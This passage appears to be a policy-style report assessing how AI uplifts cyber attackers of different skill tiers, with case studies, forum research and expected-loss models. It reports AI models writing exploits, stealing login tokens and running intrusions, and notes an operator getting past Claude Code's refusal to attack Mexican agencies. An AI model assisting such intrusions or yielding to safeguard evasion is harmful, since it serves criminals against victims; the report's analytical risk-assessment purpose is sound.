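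Anthropic called this criminal sophisticated. AI did the work of a team and helped estimate what a victim could pay, while the operator had enough experience to direct the work. The case supports the view that people with some skill gain a lot, but it provides little evidence about novices.

#### GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14. The hacktivist stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and a mailbox of 15,000 messages, then combined them with older stolen data and published a dark web service for looking up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

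The hacktivist got in mainly through a flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The flaw was a race condition, meaning the attack depends on two events happening in a particular order. By exploiting the re-installation process at the right moment, the hacktivist could create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped write and debug the exploit in a single session, and it worked on at least four sites. Nobody had documented the flaw before, so this part of the campaign went beyond the known weaknesses that a mid-tier intrusion relies on.

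Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", a term the industry mostly uses for state groups. The case shows that one person with AI can do the work of a small team, but Anthropic gives no evidence of what this person could do before using AI. The hacktivist had a purpose-built scanner that searched public software packages for exposed AI keys, and a system that switched between the stolen keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. The hacktivist was already a capable programmer if they designed these tools alone, but may have needed little more than persistence if Claude designed them.

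#### GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

These criminals came from a collective that had carried out several large data thefts, so they had methods and a way to make money before they used Claude. AI mainly made them faster. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

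AI also supplied knowledge the operators lacked. They often didn't understand a victim's systems and left the details to the agent, which could read an unfamiliar configuration and write scripts for it. They still made mistakes of their own. One affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys, yet exposed a server's address and several of the tokens that controlled the operation. This is the clearest support for CSIS's position, because an existing criminal business became much faster but not much more careful.

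#### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon's account most clearly distinguishes the attacker's contribution from the AI's. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login step, and the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

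Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, notes and source code on an unprotected server, and judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to produce attack plans, commands and a large collection of custom tools. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. In several organisations the attacker obtained every password record in the system that manages user accounts, then targeted the backup servers, a step that often precedes a ransomware attack.

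The notes also record many failures, of two kinds. Sometimes the attacker lacked the skill to compile an exploit, find out why one had failed or improvise when a plan didn't fit. A better agent could fix most of these failures. At other times the target had no usable flaw because the software had been patched or the port closed. Better use of known flaws would not help there, since the attacker would need a new flaw, a stolen password or an employee to deceive. Amazon's attacker moved on when they met strong defences of either kind.

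Headlines such as TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* made the attacker sound less skilled than in AWS's assessment, which said the attacker could already run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks. The initial break-ins may not have needed AI. FortiBleed, another campaign against the same manufacturer's devices, began in February 2026 with mass scanning and password guessing, and Uren's newsletter summarizes it without mentioning AI. In Amazon's case, AI probably helped mostly after the attacker was inside.

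#### Google's zero-day case

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day and write an exploit for it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) explains that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it on many victims, but their mistakes in setting it up probably disrupted the plan. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which fixed it. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google doesn't know which model the criminals used, but doesn't think it was Gemini.

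Finding new flaws has traditionally been work for specialists, so this case is evidence against the idea that AI only spreads mid-tier methods. However, an attacker who bypasses a second login step normally still needs the password. And a group that obtains a zero-day but bungles its use has an elite tool without elite ability, much like some of the groups that reused leaked iPhone exploits.

#### Two lone intruders

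Between 2025 and 2026, one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. CSIS says the operator was capable and directed every stage, while AI sped up the exploits and searched hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got past its safeguards and was attacking live systems 40 minutes later.

The young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies is better evidence about novices. The investigators Uren quotes found that he often typed vague requests and let Claude find the weaknesses, write the exploits and collect the data. His case comes closest to showing AI replacing skill that the attacker lacked.

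### Comparing predictions with events

The rival views predict different things, which makes it possible to compare them with what has happened:

| View | Number of attackers | Victims | Techniques | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest gain most | Rises sharply, with many newcomers | Many more, mostly poorly protected | Familiar | Hold |
| The middle gains most | Rises slowly | More for each existing group | Familiar but faster | Fall somewhat more often |
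| The gap has closed | Rises | Individuals reach the targets of spy agencies | Individuals use states' methods | Fall to individuals about as often as to states |
| The already skilled gain most | Changes little | More for a few strong groups | More new exploits | Fall more often, to a few groups |

Nobody has a reliable count of attackers. Ransomware attacks reached record levels in 2025, but that could mean more attackers or more attacks by each one. The spread of ready-made scaffolding is better evidence that the number of attackers can grow. GTG-1002 had to connect its tools itself, but free programs such as PentAGI now do much of that work. Anthropic found both GTG-50029 and the criminal GTG-50020 using such programs.

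The number of victims per attacker has clearly risen in the published cases, but Anthropic says its own cases are not typical. The cases also count victims in different units. One counts 600 firewalls, which belonged to fewer than 600 organisations because some victims owned several.

Most of the techniques were familiar, such as using stolen passwords, phishing, and attacks on exposed services and unpatched devices. Anthropic says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, but it also describes the WordPress exploit as novel. Both statements can be true if the flaw was new but of a known type. Even so, a lone hacktivist and a criminal group have both now used AI to exploit undocumented flaws, which the first two views in the table don't predict.

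The evidence on defended targets is the thinnest, and it mostly favours the defenders. The attacker Amazon reported on failed repeatedly, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach a restricted Claude model without success. The hacktivist succeeded against 14 of 42 targets and GTG-1002 against only a handful of about 30, but political websites running WordPress are probably much easier to enter than large technology companies. Unless they account for that difference, the success rates can't show that the gap has closed.

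Anthropic's claim therefore goes too far. Its cases show that a hacktivist and a Russian espionage group can organise their work the same way, with agents handling many victims at once. But the espionage group also had a tool for taking over iPhones, access to hotel networks and malware that its agents kept rebuilding to avoid detection. The same report makes a more modest claim that is better supported, that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication.

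The other three views differ partly because they use different labels. On a forum, a "skilled" user may just be someone who can program, and many such people would be at OC2 on RAND's scale. CrowdStrike's "middle" starts at about OC3. Amazon's "unsophisticated" attacker could already run hacking tools. All three labels cover people who know enough to set a task, recognise a bad answer and try again. Whether those people count as top, middle or bottom depends on whom they are compared with.

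### What criminals tell each other

If large numbers of novices had become competent intruders, some would probably have mentioned it on forums. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely. They found no significant evidence of novices succeeding with jailbroken chatbots, and no credible accounts of anyone finding new vulnerabilities with AI. Users complained that methods for getting past safeguards often stopped working within a week. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals had automated their work long before.

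The researchers later added threads up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users took up Claude in large numbers, much as ordinary programmers did, but they used it mainly for general coding. Newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* said that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for cybercrime coding. The updated paper says that the tools do multiply skill, but mostly for people who already have some. Even the sceptical evidence now points towards larger gains for the moderately skilled.

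The study has two weaknesses as evidence against wider access. First, it covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups and people who don't talk about their work. Second, a language model selected 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read closely for 2026. In the earlier data, they had found that threads chosen this way gave a "wholly misleading" picture if used alone, because they overrepresented discussions of AI coding.

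The third weakness is in the researchers' argument that if AI were transforming hacking, criminals would be selling tools and tutorials for it, as they did with earlier innovations. A criminal who rents an agent from an AI company has less need of either. The researchers themselves saw forum users ask for AI-driven bots and be told to use the companies' own products. The lack of a market is good evidence that chatbots weren't transforming hacking in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about agents in 2026.

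In GAIL (2026), an announcement from the University of Edinburgh's AI laboratory, Collier summed up the message to industry as "don't panic yet". He considers poorly secured AI systems a more immediate danger, because companies that adopt them become easy targets for unskilled criminals. If he is right, successful low-skilled attacks could become more common even if criminals learned nothing from AI.

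### Access without income

Cheaper attacks make more victims worth attacking. Suppose a small firm would pay $2,000 and an attack has a 5% chance of getting the money, for an average return of $100. If the attack takes 20 hours of someone's time at $20 an hour, it costs $400 and isn't worth trying. If an AI agent cuts this to one hour and $20 in fees, the attack costs $40 and makes an average profit of $60, even though it is no more likely to succeed.

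The same figures show why large numbers of novices haven't become rich. To earn $60,000 a year, the attacker would need 1,000 attempts and 50 paying victims, and would have to threaten each victim, negotiate, collect the payment and launder it. Hughes and colleagues argue that this routine work, rather than technical skill, holds most criminals back. Since January 2026, they have often seen forum users announce that they have finished software with AI and then complain that they can't make money from it.

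Competition reduces the income further, because buyers can pay less as more people steal the same kinds of data and access. The fall in the price of network access may already reflect this. Even the ShinyHunters affiliates looked for extra income. According to Anthropic, one claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the group had also broken into and extorted.

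Hacktivists don't need to profit from their attacks. GTG-50029 wanted to expose people for their politics, and publishing the data was enough. If access keeps getting easier while making a profit stays difficult, attacks for political causes, revenge or attention could grow faster than attacks for money.

### Which version the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the claim that AI is widening the group of people who can run competent intrusions against poorly defended targets, with the largest gains so far going to people with some technical skill. This claim is narrower than any of the four rivals. A few novices have also succeeded, and RAND's test of Claude Code suggests that many more could, but there is no sign on the forums that novice success was common by mid-2026.

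It is less certain whether wider access to mid-tier capability outweighs what the best attackers gain. The visible evidence suggests that it does, at least in the number of intrusions. CSIS reports that CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement in effectiveness when Fancy Bear, a Russian state group, built a language model into its LAMEHUG malware. But the most capable states are also the least visible, so the comparison is between criminals and the state operators who were caught.

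The claim is likely to hold through most of 2027 and could fail soon after. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. Two models released since then have exceeded both trends. Even at 4.7 months, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Most of those tasks lack active defenders, so the growth is a better guide to how quickly weak attackers will stop making Amazon's first kind of mistake, failures of skill, than to when they will get into networks with no known vulnerabilities.

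Uren thinks that ordinary hacking no longer requires frontier models, so restricting the newest ones will not reverse the change. The mid-tier pattern would end if attackers could find new flaws cheaply and reliably and also stay hidden. GTG-50029 and the criminals in Google's case already had part of the ability to find new flaws. Irregular's tests found almost no progress in staying hidden between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. If a newer model is much better at evasion, an assessor should stop relying on the mid-tier claim once attackers can get that model. Open-weight versions have recently arrived about half a year later than the newest models.

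## Adding up harm from many weak attackers and a few strong ones

Even if AI adds more intrusions by weak and mid-tier attackers than by elite ones, the elite attackers could still cause more of the extra damage, because one intrusion at a power company can cost more than a thousand at small shops. To compare the tiers, an assessor can estimate a year's losses for each one:

> Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

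The harm AI adds is this figure with AI minus the figure without it. Each attacker should stay in the tier they would belong to without AI. Otherwise, a freelancer whom AI lifts from OC2 to OC3 would make OC2 look less dangerous and OC3 more dangerous.

### How AI can change each factor

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a risk study from December 2025, cybersecurity experts discussed all four factors for OC3 groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. They disagreed on most points.

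AI could increase the number of attackers by drawing in people who lacked the technical skill. But some experts thought that joining a ransomware programme was harder than the hacking itself. The gang LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download, though victims may not take threats from an unknown attacker seriously.

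Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits takes much of a group's time, so a group that uses AI for this work could attack more often. It might still hold back, because more attacks attract more police attention.

The experts expected success to improve most among the weaker OC3 groups. But these groups may carry out fewer attacks, and ransomware operators tend to give the best-defended targets to their best affiliates. A large improvement among weak groups could therefore change average success less than its size suggests.

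**Loss.** Ransoms depend mainly on what a victim can afford, and too high a demand can put the firm out of business. AI could raise losses in other ways, for example by helping intruders reach more machines, which makes recovery more expensive, or find more damaging threats to make, such as harming a hospital's patients.

### A study of nine kinds of attack

The researchers built a separate model for each of nine attacks. The last column shows how the expected yearly loss changed when every attacker in the model used the best AI of October 2025.

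| Tier | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then changing the bank details on a real invoice | Up, by the largest ratio |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased logins, then extortion | Up |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank or retailer's systems with traffic | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Up |
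| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage against an aerospace and weapons company | Down |

Apart from the large rise in phishing, the researchers found no clear relationship between an attacker's tier and how much AI raised the risk.

For each attack, the researchers first estimated what the four factors would be without useful AI. This takes a lot of judgement. For ransomware against smaller firms, they started with about 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide and estimated how many were OC3 groups, attacked firms of the right size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through a software flaw. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

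The estimate assumes that each of 10 groups makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a 6.4% chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Recovery makes up four-fifths of that and ransom one-fifth, averaged over all victims, most of whom pay nothing. The yearly loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

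#### From test scores to losses

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to report. The researchers asked what each factor would become if a model could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. Some tasks were poorly matched to the factors. For instance, the researchers used Cybench's code-breaking tasks to help predict ransom payments.

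Nine human experts answered these questions, but only for ransomware against smaller firms. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. This is a form of Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert opinion. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for that scenario alone.

For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the roles of five different specialists. To compare its answers with those of human experts, they also gave it the scenario the experts had assessed. The model's estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. The results for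 the eight attacks may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the human experts were right. One expert gave the same estimate for every task on a benchmark, regardless of difficulty.

Finally, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picked a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplied the values, which produced a range of possible losses. These are the results from the simulated experts for ransomware against smaller firms. Each entry gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

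| Quantity | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can solve both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Yearly loss | $102 million (simple multiplication) | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $1 million difference in the last row is not a reliable measure of how much the AI of 2025 added, because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation. The simulation often gives low results because a low value at any one step pulls down the whole product. Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases gives roughly $100 million, $260 million and $590 million. Even these figures are very uncertain, since the top of the simulated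 range for 2025 is about 200 times the bottom.

#### Volume uplift and the fall in espionage

The study separates growth in the number of attacks from growth in their success rate:

> Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

The most likely values in the table give a volume uplift for ransomware against smaller firms of about 1.3 with the AI of 2025 and 2.2 with AI that can solve both benchmarks. Volume grew most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft. Volume and the other factors all fell for OC5 espionage.

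The researchers give two reasons for the fall. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would mislead elite operators and slow them down, though they admitted that such operators could probably limit the problem. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. The researchers calculated averages for quantities with this formula:

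> Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the baseline number of operations ranges from 2 to 54, with 10 most likely and an average of 16. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little might give 12 as the most likely number, with a range of 8 to 16. The modelled average then falls from 16 to 12, even though the expert predicted a rise. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI reduces espionage.

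#### Newer models

The study's "best AI" is now well out of date. It represented a model that solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and the BountyBench score came from OpenAI's o3, which was already old by October 2025. The researchers assumed that the hardest Cybench task such a model could solve was one that took the fastest human team 43 minutes. Mythos Preview has since solved all of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. The two times aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the study's estimates for AI that can solve both benchmarks probably fit today's models better. Neither benchmark can show how much further the risk has risen, because scores can't exceed 100%.

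### A worked example with two tiers

All the figures in this example are invented. The weak tier consists of low-resource criminals and the strong tier of elite teams.

| | Weak tier | Strong tier |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 20 teams |
| Attempts or operations each per year | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 50% |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $2 million |
| **Yearly loss without AI** | **$100 million** | **$200 million** |
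| Effect of AI on volume | Up by half | Doubles |
| Chance of success with AI | 2% | 55% |
| **Yearly loss with AI** | **$300 million** | **$440 million** |

AI triples the weak tier's harm and multiplies the strong tier's by 2.2, so the weak tier gains more as a ratio. In dollars the strong tier gains more, $240 million against $200 million. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse that order:

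| Change to the example | Harm AI adds in the weak tier | Harm AI adds in the strong tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | **$240 million** |
| The extra weak attacks come from newcomers who succeed 0.5% of the time | $125 million | **$240 million** |
| Weak attackers succeed 5% of the time | **$650 million** | $240 million |
| AI lets strong attackers raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion event by 1 percentage point | $200 million | **$340 million** |
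| AI lets weak attackers do so instead | **$300 million** | $240 million |

In the third case, the weak tier causes $750 million in total losses. The weak tier adds more harm than the strong one once its success rate with AI passes about 2.3%. No available evidence is precise enough to distinguish a 2% success rate from a 2.5% one among real criminals, so an assessor who reports only one ranking hides its uncertainty.

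An assessor can't always estimate the factors separately. For example, people whom AI draws into crime are probably less skilled than existing criminals, so the number of attacks may rise while the average success rate falls.

The December 2025 study includes a way to work out which factor matters most. In a model where the factors multiply and all of them rise, the formula is:

> Factor's share of the increase = log(factor's own multiple) ÷ log(multiple for total harm)

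In the original example, success accounts for 63% of the increase in the weak tier (log 2 ÷ log 3), while volume accounts for 88% of the increase in the strong tier (log 2 ÷ log 2.2). Safeguards that make attacks fail would therefore help most in the weak tier, and limits on the number of operations would help most in the strong tier. No single factor dominated when the researchers applied the method to their nine attacks.

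### What the sum leaves out

The risk study converts all harm to dollars, including the theft of missile designs. But some harm has no clear price. A contractor's fee for breaking into an inbox shows what the buyer would pay, but it is a poor measure of the damage to the country whose mail is stolen. An assessor can instead calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. In the case where weak attackers succeed 5% of the time, AI still adds more harm in the strong tier if each success there does more than about $5.4 million of damage. A government may find it easier to judge whether stolen missile designs exceed that threshold than to value them exactly. The same method works for sabotage that a state prepares but may never carry out.

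If the weak tier's 6,000 successes a year were independent and each cost exactly $50,000, the yearly total would stay within about $8 million of $300 million in 19 years out of 20. But real victims share software and suppliers, so a single flaw might give attackers 60,000 successes one year in ten and none in the other nine. The average would still be $300 million a year, but the bad year would cost $3 billion, and there may be too few specialists to help every victim at once.

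The links between criminals can also lead to double counting. An access broker causes a small loss directly, and most of the harm comes when a ransomware group uses the stolen login. If an assessor attributes the full loss to both the broker and the group, the total is too high.

Criminals who can't get paid or launder the proceeds will eventually stop trying, so multiplying today's loss per attack by a much larger number of attacks may exaggerate future harm. But victims have to pay for recovery whether or not the attacker earns anything. In the study's ransomware model, a novice who learns only after a break-in how hard it is to collect a ransom has already done most of the damage.

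The Frontier Model Forum says that developers must also consider how their models help defenders. The risk study doesn't model this, partly because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Some defenders have adopted AI quickly, though. Google used it to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed the flaw before release. Such a fix benefits everyone who uses the program, including firms with no security staff.

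### Poorly defended organisations

An average success rate can obscure large differences in risk between targets. If a fifth of the weak tier's targets have poor defences, and attackers succeed 4.5% of the time against them and about 0.1% of the time against the rest, the average is 1%. AI could raise that average to 5% by increasing the success rate against the poorly defended fifth to 24.5%, even if the rate against the rest stayed the same. The 5% case in the worked example therefore doesn't require AI to defeat good defences.

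Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call such targets "trailing-edge organizations". These organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

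Like Irregular, Murphy and Stone argue that many of these firms have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce. Well-paid software jobs and the risk of arrest helped keep the number of trained criminals far below the number of vulnerable firms. Under those conditions, a firm could reasonably decide that better security wasn't worth the money. If AI replaces enough of the attackers' labour, that decision becomes a bad one, but firms tend to spend more on security only after an attack.

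This also complicates the claim that AI will favour defenders in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first, because it needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. At high levels of investment, further increases help the defender, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws. Murphy and Stone reply that many firms won't make that investment. Large technology companies could gain an advantage over attackers while a dentist's office or a small council falls further behind.

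The argument is convincing about who is exposed, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many extra attacks to expect. The dollar sum also understates the problem. A $50,000 loss that a large firm would barely notice can close a small one, and when a company leaks its customers' data, the customers bear much of the loss. Firms have little reason to spend money preventing losses that fall on other people.

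### Checking the figures against reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes one of the most detailed yearly counts of cybercrime losses. People reported $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, up 26% from 2024, in just over a million complaints, according to SecurityWeek. Fraud made up about 85% of the total, as Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports. Break-ins account for much less:

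| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise (tricking a company into paying the wrong account) | $3 billion |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion |
| Data breach | $435 million |
| Extortion | $122.5 million |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million |

The figures for extortion and ransomware come from CyberScoop, and the others from IC3. The last three categories add up to about $590 million, or 3% of all reported losses. A 10% rise in investment fraud losses would add $860 million, more than those three categories combined. An assessor who counts only network intrusions may therefore miss most of the money that criminals take with AI's help.

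For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. Security Point Break (2026) reports that $632 million of this came from investment fraud and $30 million from business email compromise. These figures depend on victims mentioning AI, so they could understate or overstate the losses it caused. Many victims can't tell that a message came from a model, and some of the fraudsters who used AI would have stolen the same money without it.

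The ransomware figure is too low. The risk study's estimate for just ten groups working without AI is about three times as large, and Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware actors worldwide in 2025. Many victims don't report attacks to the FBI, and those that do may leave out the cost of recovery. The researchers checked their model against Chainalysis's figures. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were working as affiliates earned as much as those in the ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis had put the 2024 total at $813 million, so the baseline is at least plausible.

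In *AI is reshaping cyber risk*, the cyber insurer Resilience reports that in the first half of 2026 AI mainly made old methods, such as phishing, more effective. Its claims did not include the most striking AI attacks, such as JADEPUFFER. That ransomware operation, described by Sysdig, went from reconnaissance to destroying data with no human operator and corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. Resilience's data covers only its own clients, who probably have better security than most small firms, so it would largely miss attacks on the least protected.

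None of these sources can be used to check the figures for the strong tier. Spies rarely cause a loss that a victim would report to the FBI or claim from an insurer, and many victims never learn that they were spied on.

### Expected loss or worst case

A 1-point rise in the yearly chance of a $10 billion event adds $100 million to expected loss, the same as 2,000 thefts of $50,000 each. But the thefts happen every year, while the rare event has a 90% chance of not happening in the next ten years. If the true rise were 0.1 points, that chance would be 99%. Ten years without the event would therefore be very weak evidence about which figure was right, although the larger one adds ten times as much to expected loss.

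GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, asked experts to estimate this risk for one kind of attack in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. If AI that could create such worms became widely available, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, which is close to or more than all the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. The sample was small and GovAI stresses the uncertainty, but if the estimates are even roughly right, rare events could cause more damage than the routine losses in both tiers.

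A highly damaging worm doesn't have to come from an elite team. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on an exploit that someone else had built, and a criminal who lost control of a worm could do similar damage. An assessor therefore shouldn't automatically attribute all the worst cases to strong attackers.

The two ways of ranking can give opposite answers. This comparison combines two of the invented cases, the weak tier with a 5% success rate and the strong tier with the added 1% chance of a $10 billion event:

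| Measure | Weak tier | Strong tier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | **$750 million** | $540 million |
| Loss in a very bad year (one in 200) | About $770 million | **About $10.4 billion** |

Expected loss suits decisions about frequent harm that people can recover from. A government can use it to divide money between fraud police and free security help for small firms, and an insurer can use it to set premiums. An AI company can use it to adjust the safeguards on a model it hosts, since the company can tighten them again if losses rise.

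Worst-case ranking makes more sense when a mistake would be very hard to reverse, as when deciding whether to publish a model's weights or how to protect a power grid. An insurer also needs the worst-case figure to decide how much to hold in reserve, since premiums based on average losses won't cover a year with $10 billion in claims.

A literal worst case has no limit, though, because someone can always imagine a larger disaster. An assessor can avoid this by fixing a probability first, such as one year in 200, or by estimating the chance that losses will exceed a stated amount. The risk study's researchers suggest that decision-makers may prefer the second figure to an expected loss. They also warn that their method handles extreme events poorly, because experts find it hard to judge rare disasters while estimating an average, and they recommend modelling those events separately.
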